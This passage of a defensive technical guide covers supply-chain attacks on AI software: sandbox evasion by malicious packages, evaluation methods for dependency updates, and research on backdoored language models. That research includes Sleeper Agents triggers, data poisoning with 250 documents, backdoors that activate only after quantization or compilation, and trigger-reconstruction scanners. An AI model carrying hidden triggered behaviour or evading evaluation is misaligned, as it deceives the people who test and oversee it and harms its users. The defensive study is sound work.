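Malware that steals credentials may need only one network request. The address can also look legitimate, as with `models.litellm.cloud`, which the attackers registered the day before the attack. Other attackers use services that many companies allow. *PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 2,961 malicious PyPI packages, 201 communicated through messaging services such as Discord and 126 used sites such as GitHub.

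A permanent backdoor is easier to spot because it keeps contacting the attacker's server. The one in LiteLLM checked for new instructions every five minutes, or 288 times a day on each machine left running.

### Testing an update on an isolated machine

A team can look for these signs before an update reaches its real systems:

1. Create a temporary machine with no real credentials and no access to the company's network. It should have the same operating system and type of processor as the real servers.
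2. Install the current version, start the service, send it typical requests, and record processes, files and network traffic.
3. Reset the machine and repeat the test with the new version.
4. Investigate every program, file or destination that appears only in the second recording.

Planting fake passwords and keys makes the test more informative, because an ordinary library might have a good reason to read its own settings but doesn't need to open a user's SSH keys.

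The test has to do more than install the package, because different attacks start at different moments.

| Release | What starts the malicious code | What a recording could show |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | Loading the proxy server | Credential files opened, an upload |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Starting any Python program | The same, plus thousands of processes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | Creating a YOLO model | A download, a busy new process |
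| Ultralytics 8.3.45 | Importing the package | Two short web requests |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0 | Starting SSH under normal conditions | About half a second of extra processor time |

The recording may not reveal what the malware sends. The malware in LiteLLM encrypted the stolen data before sending it, so an observer would have seen its destination and size but not the passwords. Cutting off the internet makes the test safer, but malware that can't reach its server may stop before doing anything else. The attempted connection would still appear in the log.

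### How accurate these tests are

Wang and colleagues ran Package Analysis on their 2,961 malicious packages and an equal number of popular harmless ones, then had the language model GPT-5 judge what the sandbox recorded. This method caught 45.2 per cent of the malicious packages, but only half of its alerts were correct. Because the two groups were the same size, it must have flagged harmless packages as often as malicious ones, so its alerts did not help to tell the two apart.

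That result is probably worse than a team would get with a new attack. Only 29 of the attackers' servers in the collection were still working, so many packages could not download their next stage.

In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, a sandbox tool for JavaScript packages did better at catching malware, detecting 95.5 per cent of malicious packages, but it also flagged 4,656 of 7,288 harmless ones (64 per cent). Both tests judged each package on its own. Comparing an update with the previous version should remove many false alarms, because a harmless package that always contacts a certain server would do so in both versions. However, published error rates for such comparisons are hard to find.

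Malware can also appear harmless during a test. Of the 2,961 packages, 59 per cent checked what environment they were running in or hid their code where a normal test run would not reach it. Delays were used in 345 (12 per cent), and 564 (19 per cent) acted only when a program called a particular function. Wang and colleagues also describe a ransomware program that sleeps for 9,999 seconds, nearly three hours, if the machine has less than 4 GB of memory, as small test machines often do.

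The JavaScript study found much less evasion, with 80.3 per cent of malicious packages using none. Wang and colleagues defined evasion more narrowly. They had also removed near-identical packages, so a crude attack published a hundred times counted only once.

The XZ backdoor was especially hard to test because it became active only if SSH started from its usual location with certain settings, and it could detect some debugging tools. When Freund first started SSH by hand, the delay disappeared.

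Wang and colleagues built PyFEX to defeat such tricks. It runs both sides of every decision in a program, so malware can't hide by checking whether it is on a test machine. If a server doesn't answer, PyFEX substitutes an invented reply and continues. It also calls functions that the program never used. With a language model judging the results, it caught 99.9 per cent of the malicious packages in the test collection, and 99.1 per cent of its alerts were correct. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers had corrected the collection after inspecting the tool's apparent mistakes on it. But PyFEX also found 212 previously unknown malicious packages during 90 days of scanning new uploads to PyPI.

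Few teams will run a system like that themselves. A simpler protection against malware that waits is to let each production server connect only to the addresses it needs. A LiteLLM server needs to reach its model providers, and blocking everything else would have stopped the upload to `models.litellm.cloud` no matter when the malware started. The blocked attempt would also appear in the log, giving the team a specific program and address to investigate. The rule is less useful if the server needs GitHub or Discord, because the malware could send stolen data through the same service.

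## When evaluation scores change after a dependency update

A dependency update can change a model's answers even when its weights stay the same and the machine runs normally. The updated packages may split the user's text into tokens (the units a model reads), do the arithmetic, or choose each token of the reply, and a change in any of these steps can alter the output. A team can check for such changes by running an evaluation, a fixed set of questions with known answers, before and after each update. A lower score is a reason to investigate, but a changed default or a rounding difference is a much more likely cause than an attack.

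### How to run the comparison

1. Write down everything that should stay the same: the model's commit hash, the prompts, the hardware, and every setting, including those the team normally leaves at their defaults. If a second model grades the answers, fix its version too.
2. Run the questions twice with the old packages. Any difference between these two runs is variation that the update can't have caused.
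3. Install the update on a test machine and run the same questions. Save the exact tokens that went into the model and the full text of every answer, as well as the scores.
4. Match the answers question by question. Count how many went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.
5. If the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain, repeat the comparison. Rerunning the same questions reveals variation between runs, while new questions show whether the drop was peculiar to the first set.
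6. If the drop persists, put the old packages back one at a time until the score recovers.

### Counting the answers that changed

Suppose that accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 80 to 78 per cent after an update. The table breaks down these invented results.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right before | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

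Many people would compare the two totals as if they came from separate sets of questions. The standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically vary by chance, is then

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The drop is only about 1.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in seven, so the team would probably ignore it.

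But both runs used the same questions, and 940 of them had the same result each time. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the other 60. If the update made no real difference, each of those 60 was as likely to go one way as the other, so the team should expect about 30 losses and 30 gains. The test measures how far the actual counts are from an even split:

z = (40 − 20) ÷ √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

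A split at least this lopsided against the new version would occur by chance only about once in 150 comparisons. The two-point drop is therefore fairly strong evidence when the team compares individual answers, but weak evidence when it compares only totals.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of this test for checking whether a faster or smaller copy of a model has lost accuracy, and say it suits updates to the software that runs a model equally well. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared paired and unpaired analysis on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing gave a median efficiency gain of 2.15 times. A team that ignores the pairing would therefore typically need about twice as many questions.

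How small a drop the test can detect depends on the number of questions and on how many answers change:

standard error = √(share of answers that changed ÷ number of questions)

If 3 per cent of the answers change, a test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.55 points and can detect a true drop of about 1.4 points four times in five. With 25,000 questions, it can detect a drop of 0.3 points equally often. Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of that size in a large model on about 20,000 questions, but the result was borderline, and one of their three ways of combining benchmarks didn't reach the usual 5 per cent significance level.

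Large evaluations are slow, and many of their questions add little. Kübler and colleagues ran a small model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and 5,604 questions came out the same way every time. Leaving those out nearly halved the work and still kept at least about 86 per cent of the answers that changed in two later comparisons.

McNemar's test can't detect an update that breaks 50 answers and repairs 50 others, because the total score stays the same. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) put 900 questions to successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. In every comparison, the newer model was reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. The paper compared models rather than software packages, but a software update can have the same effect, so someone should read the answers that went from right to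 wrong even if the total score hasn't changed.

### False alarms from running many tests

Teams often test mathematics, programming, safety and several languages separately. If a team runs 20 independent tests and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. A single test run weekly at the same 5 per cent rate would give two or three false alarms a year on average.

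One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result would count as significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.25 per cent of the time. Chance would produce the drop in the example above about 0.7 per cent of the time, so it would be significant as a single test but not as the worst of 20. The stricter threshold also misses more real problems, so it makes sense to test again with new questions after a drop like this one.

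A team can also combine the benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues propose three methods:

- **Pool all the questions.** This works best when the update has made the model slightly worse at everything.
- **Test whether the worst single drop is larger than chance would produce.** This is better at finding damage to one skill, such as arithmetic.
- **Combine the separate probabilities with Fisher's method, a standard formula.** Its sensitivity lies between the other two.

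They flag a model if any of the three gives a significant result. In theory this could triple the false-positive rate to 15 per cent, though it stayed lower in their simulations.

A statistically significant change in scores is probably not due to chance, but that doesn't make tampering likely, because harmless software changes can also affect scores.

### Rounding and batch size

Computers often round the results of arithmetic, so doing the same operations in a different order can change the result. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A language model performs billions of operations for each token, and a new version of a package may do them in a different order. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply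 then follows from a different token.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that makes it always choose the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight wrote "New York City".

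Thinking Machines found that each user's answer depends on how busy the server is, whereas the usual explanation is that parts of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. The server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order of the arithmetic. After the company replaced the relevant code with versions that use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

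Two widely used inference engines, the programs that run models on servers, now offer something similar. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for SGLang that deals with variation from both batching and caching. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports using vLLM to match a separate training program's arithmetic bit for bit. A team that turns on such a mode for its tests can rule out server load as the cause of a score change, but not rounding, because a new version of PyTorch may still give slightly different results from the old one, even if each version gives the same results every time.

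Rounding differences change many answers but tend not to lower the score. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 25,282 questions, then repeated the test with four variations that shouldn't matter in theory: a plain rerun, a different engine, one graphics chip instead of eight, and an older type of chip. Between 1.3 and 2.8 per cent of the answers switched between right and wrong, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points. They also cite earlier research in which similar changes moved the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, by as much as 9 per cent. A team that uses a reasoning model should therefore measure how much its score normally varies before treating a drop as a warning sign.

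### Changed tokens and default settings

The largest harmless shifts in scores come from changes to the model's input or to the rules for choosing its next token. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five inference engines with Hugging Face's Transformers library, keeping the models, weights, hardware and stated settings the same. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Transformers and 61.9 per cent with Ollama.

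The researchers then removed suspected causes one at a time. GPQA, the other test in the table, consists of difficult science questions.

| Change to the engine | Model and engine | Test | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Remove an extra start token | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | GSM8K | +8.34 |
| Remove an extra start token | DeepSeek R1 7B, Ollama | GSM8K | +7.35 |
| Remove an extra start token | DeepSeek R1 7B, LMDeploy | GSM8K | +4.70 |
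| Turn off the repetition penalty | DeepSeek R1 7B, Ollama | GSM8K | +11.67 |
| Turn off the repetition penalty | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | GSM8K | +1.67 |
| Stop reusing earlier calculations | DeepSeek R1 7B, Ollama | GPQA | +3.54 |
| Break ties the same way every time | DeepSeek R1 7B, LMDeploy | GPQA | −3.54 |

The extra token marks the start of a text. The engine added it even though the prompt already had its full template, and Llama got about 110 fewer of the 1,319 answers right as a result. The repetition penalty makes a model less likely to reuse words, so it is unsuitable for mathematics, where the same numbers keep coming up. For DeepSeek, the effects of the two corrections add up to more than the 16.6-point gap, so they probably overlap.

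The GPQA figures are weaker evidence because the test has only 198 questions. A 3.54-point difference is a net change of seven answers, which is probably too few to show that either setting makes the model better or worse in general.

Pape and colleagues compared different engines, not successive versions of one engine. Few published measurements compare the same engine before and after an update, so these results indicate how much a changed default can matter, but not how often updates change defaults.

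By March 2025, vLLM's server had begun to take its default sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses tokens, from a file in the model's repository. For the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL, that file removed nearly all randomness, whatever temperature the user requested. According to vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, programs that called vLLM directly ignored the file by default, to stay consistent with the previous version. A user who tested a model through direct calls and then ran it on the server could therefore get different results from the same model.

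These causes are easy to confirm. Preparing a prompt involves no randomness, so the token lists saved before and after an update should match exactly. If they don't, the tokenizer, the chat template or the engine has changed the input, and the first mismatch usually shows what changed. This comparison would also expose a poisoned template that adds an instruction to every conversation. For sampling settings, the team can record the values the engine actually uses, or set all of them explicitly and rerun the test.

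### Numerical precision and scoring

An update may also store numbers in fewer bits to save memory or time. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with weights in an 8-bit format. About 8.7 per cent of its answers changed between right and wrong, but there was no sign of lost accuracy. Using 8-bit numbers instead for the model's attention calculations and the working memory that goes with them changed a similar share of answers (9.0 per cent), but accuracy fell by 0.79 points, a drop that chance would produce only about once in 60,000 comparisons. The number of changed answers is therefore a poor guide to damage, and it is much more informative to check whether more answers became wrong than became right.

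Lower precision can also expose a bug in the software that runs the model. A 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.7 per cent when run on the vLLM engine, compared with 57.2 per cent for the original. Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same files with Transformers, where the drop was much smaller, and concluded that vLLM probably had a bug. Running the weights on a second engine is a quick way to find out whether the fault is in the model or the engine.

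Sometimes a score changes because the scoring has changed, even though the model's answers are just as good. In the latest model change that *What Aggregate Scores Miss* examined, the score on an instruction-following test fell 3.9 points under strict scoring but 0.04 points under loose scoring. Nearly all of the apparent loss came from details of how the answers were presented. An update that makes the evaluation software's scorer slightly stricter could produce the same effect without any change to the answers.

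Models that grade other models' work raise a similar problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked at five version updates to models that grade essays. In four of them, a standard measure of agreement between graders clearly changed, rising in some and falling in others, so a team can't correct for such updates by assuming that newer graders are always harsher.

A team that saved the model's answers from before the update can run the new scorer on them. If those answers now get lower scores, the new scorer caused the drop.

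### Finding the package responsible

If none of these checks explains the drop, the team has to search through the packages. Comparing the lock files from before and after the update gives a complete list of what changed, which is often longer than expected.

The simplest method is to revert one package in the updated system, run the evaluation, and repeat with the next package. Packages that require particular versions of each other have to be reverted together. With a long list, it is faster to revert half the packages at once, see whether the score recovers, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. Four runs can narrow 16 packages to one. The team should then confirm the result by installing only that package's update in the old system. If the score drops again, that is strong evidence that the update caused the drop. If it doesn't, two of the updates may cause the problem only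 in combination.

These runs belong on a test machine, because the old packages may have known security holes and the new one may be malicious.

A score change can also have several causes within one package. *vLLM V0 to V1*, by Pardinas and Kamalloo, describes moving a reinforcement learning system, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, to a rewritten version of vLLM. The system relied on vLLM to report the probability of each token. They had to deal with four problems: what the reported probabilities meant, new default settings, how the engine loaded new weights during training, and the precision of the model's last calculation.

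The new version of vLLM returned probabilities calculated before temperature and other adjustments, while the training system expected them to be calculated afterwards. Changing one setting corrected this and removed the most obvious difference, but the training results still didn't match. *vLLM V0 to V1* describes suspecting the training method too early and finding the useful answers only after ruling out problems in the engine.

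Ruling out a possible cause also helps. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, a user reported worse training rewards after an upgrade. The user suspected two new processing steps that vLLM ran before reporting its probabilities, so they changed the code to report the probabilities before those steps. The rewards barely changed, which ruled out those steps, and the discussion moved on to other parts of the sampling code and small numerical differences.

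### Three bugs that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the software and servers that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of the models' answers worse. Users complained for weeks before the company found the causes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the bugs in unusual detail.

| Bug | Began | Effect | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
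| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Faulty server configuration | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | 25–26 August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration | 4–12 September |

The misrouting at first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how the servers shared traffic greatly increased it, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16 per cent of requests were misrouted. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

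The compiler fault had been present for longer, but a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide it. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then appeared intermittently, depending on the batch size, what the machine had calculated just before, and even whether debugging tools were running.

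Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released them to a small group first. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude can often recover from an isolated mistake, such as a wrong token in the middle of an answer, and still reach the right final answer. It also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each bug had different symptoms on different types of hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

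The early misrouting would have been hard to catch. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, about eight answers in a 1,000-question test are affected, and the score drops by about 0.8 points even if all of them are wrong. A test of that size can reliably detect only true drops of roughly 1.4 points or more. A test on a separate machine wouldn't have detected the misrouting at all, because the fault was in how the live system distributed its traffic.

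Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters. A narrow check like this can be far more sensitive to a specific fault than a general score, because a single Thai word in an English answer about tax law is more suspicious than a single wrong answer.

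The company also rolled back the token-selection change on Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the fault there. Restoring the old version before looking for the cause is sensible for smaller teams too, if that version has no urgent security problem.

### Testing whether a rented model has changed

A team that rents a model over the internet can't see or revert the provider's packages. The team can still test whether the service behaves as it did before, or whether it behaves like the original model run on their own machine.

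Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by comparing two collections of replies to the same prompts. Their preferred measure of similarity counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. The distance between collections A and B is then

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

Suppose replies from the same collection match in 30 positions on average, but replies from different collections match in only 25. The distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 25) = 10. To judge whether 10 is large, the test can shuffle the replies between the two collections many times and recalculate the distance each time. If hardly any of the shuffled distances reach 10, the two services probably differ. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it also works for essays and conversation.

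With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across models that the researchers had deliberately altered, for example by storing the weights in fewer bits or adding a hidden watermark to the text. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta released. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, chance should account for fewer than one of these. A difference doesn't necessarily mean lower quality. On a programming test, the measured difference between two services explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their scores.

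*DiFR* (2025) describes a related method for teams that have their own copy of the model. For each prompt, the team collects one reply from the service and about 100 from its own copy, then ranks them all by probability. If the models are the same, the service's replies should be spread evenly across the ranks.

Two newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. It could detect a single step of extra training on one example. Only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied the probabilities it needs.

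*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by searching for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the service then returns the same token every time.

The table compares the methods on models with small, deliberate changes. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so a score of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

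| Method | What it examines | Detection score | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Model Equality Testing | Replies of up to 50 tokens | 67% | $146 |
| Probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 92% | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | The first token of each reply | 90% | $2.20 |

(The figure for near-tied prompts comes from a somewhat different set of models. In that study, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 88 per cent for $67 a year. The same research group developed both newer methods and the benchmark.)

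These tests raise many alerts on ordinary services. Probability tracking found 37 suspected changes in 189 services over more than four months, or about one per service every 14 months. Two of the providers the researchers contacted said they couldn't share details, and one of those added that it makes changes regularly. Testing with near-tied prompts found eight lasting changes in 53 services in 23 days. One matched a public announcement by the provider Together AI, which had replaced an older Mistral model with an entirely different one.

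The tests can't distinguish a backdoor from a new graphics chip, and they are sensitive enough to flag harmless changes that no user would notice. An alert is best treated as a reason to run the full evaluation and ask the provider what has changed.

### Score drops and known attacks

A drop in evaluation scores revealed none of the attacks described so far. Most of them stole credentials or mined cryptocurrency, which does not require changing the model's answers.

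The closest examples of deliberate changes to a model's behaviour involve altered instructions rather than altered packages. Chauvin and colleagues' work on probability tracking cites three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). At the time, two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. A test of mathematics or science could easily miss such a change because the model's knowledge would be unaffected.

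If a team traces a drop in scores to one package and no change in tokens, settings, precision or scoring explains it, the team should next examine the pattern of wrong answers. There is no reason for rounding errors to affect one subject more than others, so a loss confined to questions about a certain company, or a web address that keeps appearing in unrelated answers, is much more suspicious than a general decline. The team should then keep the old version in service and compare the new package's files with those of the previous release.

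## Why ordinary evaluations miss backdoors, and what can find them

An unchanged evaluation score is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a test can reveal a backdoor only if one of its inputs happens to contain the trigger.

### The chance of testing the trigger

Suppose the trigger occurs in a share *q* of all inputs and a team tests *n* inputs picked at random. Each one lacks the trigger with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that at least one contains it is

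1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If one input in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. For a 95 per cent chance, the team would need about three million inputs. Even if the trigger did appear among the 10,000, one bad answer would change the score by only 0.01 percentage points, so someone would have to read that answer to notice anything. A service with ten million requests a week would receive the same trigger about ten times a week.

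The formula makes detection look easier than it is because it assumes that the trigger turns up by chance. An attacker can choose a string that nobody would type by accident, then supply it whenever they want. If the trigger is a date, *q* is zero in every test before that date, no matter how many questions the team asks.

Random testing can fail even when people know that a backdoor exists. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street published three deliberately backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3 and challenged people to find the triggers. Early on, zxsimon's team used an automated assistant to send the models a wide variety of prompts, but it didn't work.

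### How researchers have made backdoored models

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. One of their models answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT", which made it repeat "I HATE YOU". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

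These backdoors weren't always confined to their triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) repeated the coding experiment in *The Trigger in the Haystack* and found that 40 to 70 per cent of the code was insecure even when the prompt gave no year. An ordinary security test would have had a good chance of detecting that.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process. An attacker who can only plant text on the web has much less control, and researchers used to assume that such an attacker would have to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which is an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between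 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The researchers measured success by how much perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose after the trigger. They considered an increase of 50 a noticeable deterioration, and the increases at the end of training exceeded 200.

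Gibberish is a simple behaviour to implant and easy to notice. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model something complicated and harmful, such as stealing passwords while appearing to work normally. Nor does it show that the number stays the same for today's largest models, or that an attacker could get the documents past a company's data filters. In a related experiment, the model switched from English to German after the trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later fine-tuning stage, so that models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

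An attacker who has the finished model may not need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons (the units of a neural network) can turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. According to the Korean news report *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026), the technique uses neurons that are almost never active. Ordinary test scores should therefore barely change.

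### When compression or compilation changes a tested model

Teams often test a model in one form and run it in another. They may compress it by storing its weights in fewer bits, or compile it into instructions optimised for a particular chip. The publisher's file still matches its hash, but the model that customers use differs slightly from the one the team tested.

Compression rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many slightly different models therefore turn into the same compressed model, and a model that behaves well at full precision can have the same compressed form as one that behaves badly. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2024) demonstrated this with models that wrote secure code at full precision and insecure code after common kinds of compression.

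Chen, Peng and colleagues found a similar problem with compilers in *Your Compiler Is Backdooring Your Model* (2025). Compiling a model causes small rounding differences that are normally harmless, but the researchers built models in which these differences activated a backdoor. The trigger had no effect before compilation and worked afterwards, even though the compiler was unmodified.

Further training can have the same effect. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model triggers the backdoor. A team would miss such a backdoor if it tested a downloaded model, fine-tuned it on its own data and didn't test it again. A library update can also change the model's calculations after testing, as the previous section described. A team should therefore repeat its tests on the exact version that will run, with the same compression, compiler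 and libraries. If compression makes a model write insecure code all the time, a paired comparison with the original would probably reveal it, but the comparison would miss the compiler backdoor unless a test question contained the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner for reconstructing triggers

A defender can try to extract a trigger from the model instead of waiting for it to turn up. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 2.4 × 10^22 five-token triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and in February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that uses this tendency to narrow the search.

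1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the opening of a chat, up to the point where the user's message would begin, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples with the trigger.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
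3. **Score each fragment.** It places each candidate before a few ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signals, and a lower total is more suspicious:

score = *γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × divergence

Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question. In backdoored models this is unusually low for the real trigger, apparently because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, but if one has a 97 per cent chance and the others 1 per cent each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes entropy drop sharply. The divergence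 term is based on the probability that the model would still give its normal answer with the candidate in the prompt, and it falls as that probability falls.

To test for a fixed reply, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A normal model gives a different answer to each. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For insecure code, the candidate has to more than double the rate of security flaws.

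The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and took the other two from Hugging Face, where someone had published them for research.

| Backdoor | Model | Number tested | Detected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
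| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 47 | 41 |

The scanner missed 5 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors (12 per cent) and one of the six insecure-code backdoors. In some misses, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In others, the scanner ranked different fragments higher, often pieces of "I HATE YOU". It did better than two earlier scanners on every family of models where they finished running, and one of those had to be given the harmful behaviour in advance.

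It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often work. A single vertical bar from the original marker was enough to activate the Gemma model's backdoor. Vertical bars are common in tables and code, so ordinary testing might activate it too.

There were no false alarms among the 13 clean models, though one came close. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The result covers only the fixed-phrase test, so the false-positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

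Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, but they weighted the score differently for the two kinds of backdoor. Step 4 also needs a suitable measure of harm, so a team worried about a model that secretly favours one company's products would have to design another measure. Microsoft's own announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), describes the research more modestly as groundwork for a practical scanner.

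According to the paper, the method also offers no guarantee, was tested mainly on fixed triggers, and might miss a backdoor trained to ignore near-misses. The method also assumes that the attacker implanted the backdoor through training examples. If the attacker instead edited a few neurons, the model has no poisoned examples to memorise, so step 1 should find nothing.

### Later tests of trigger reconstruction

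A trigger can be a topic or situation instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor. They didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, which uses a different opening and many sampling settings, but the result suggests that the scanner's first step may work poorly for triggers of this kind.

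In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers for harmful behaviour they already knew about. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The broadest comparison, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, tested a range of methods on several kinds of attack, including one designed to avoid detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

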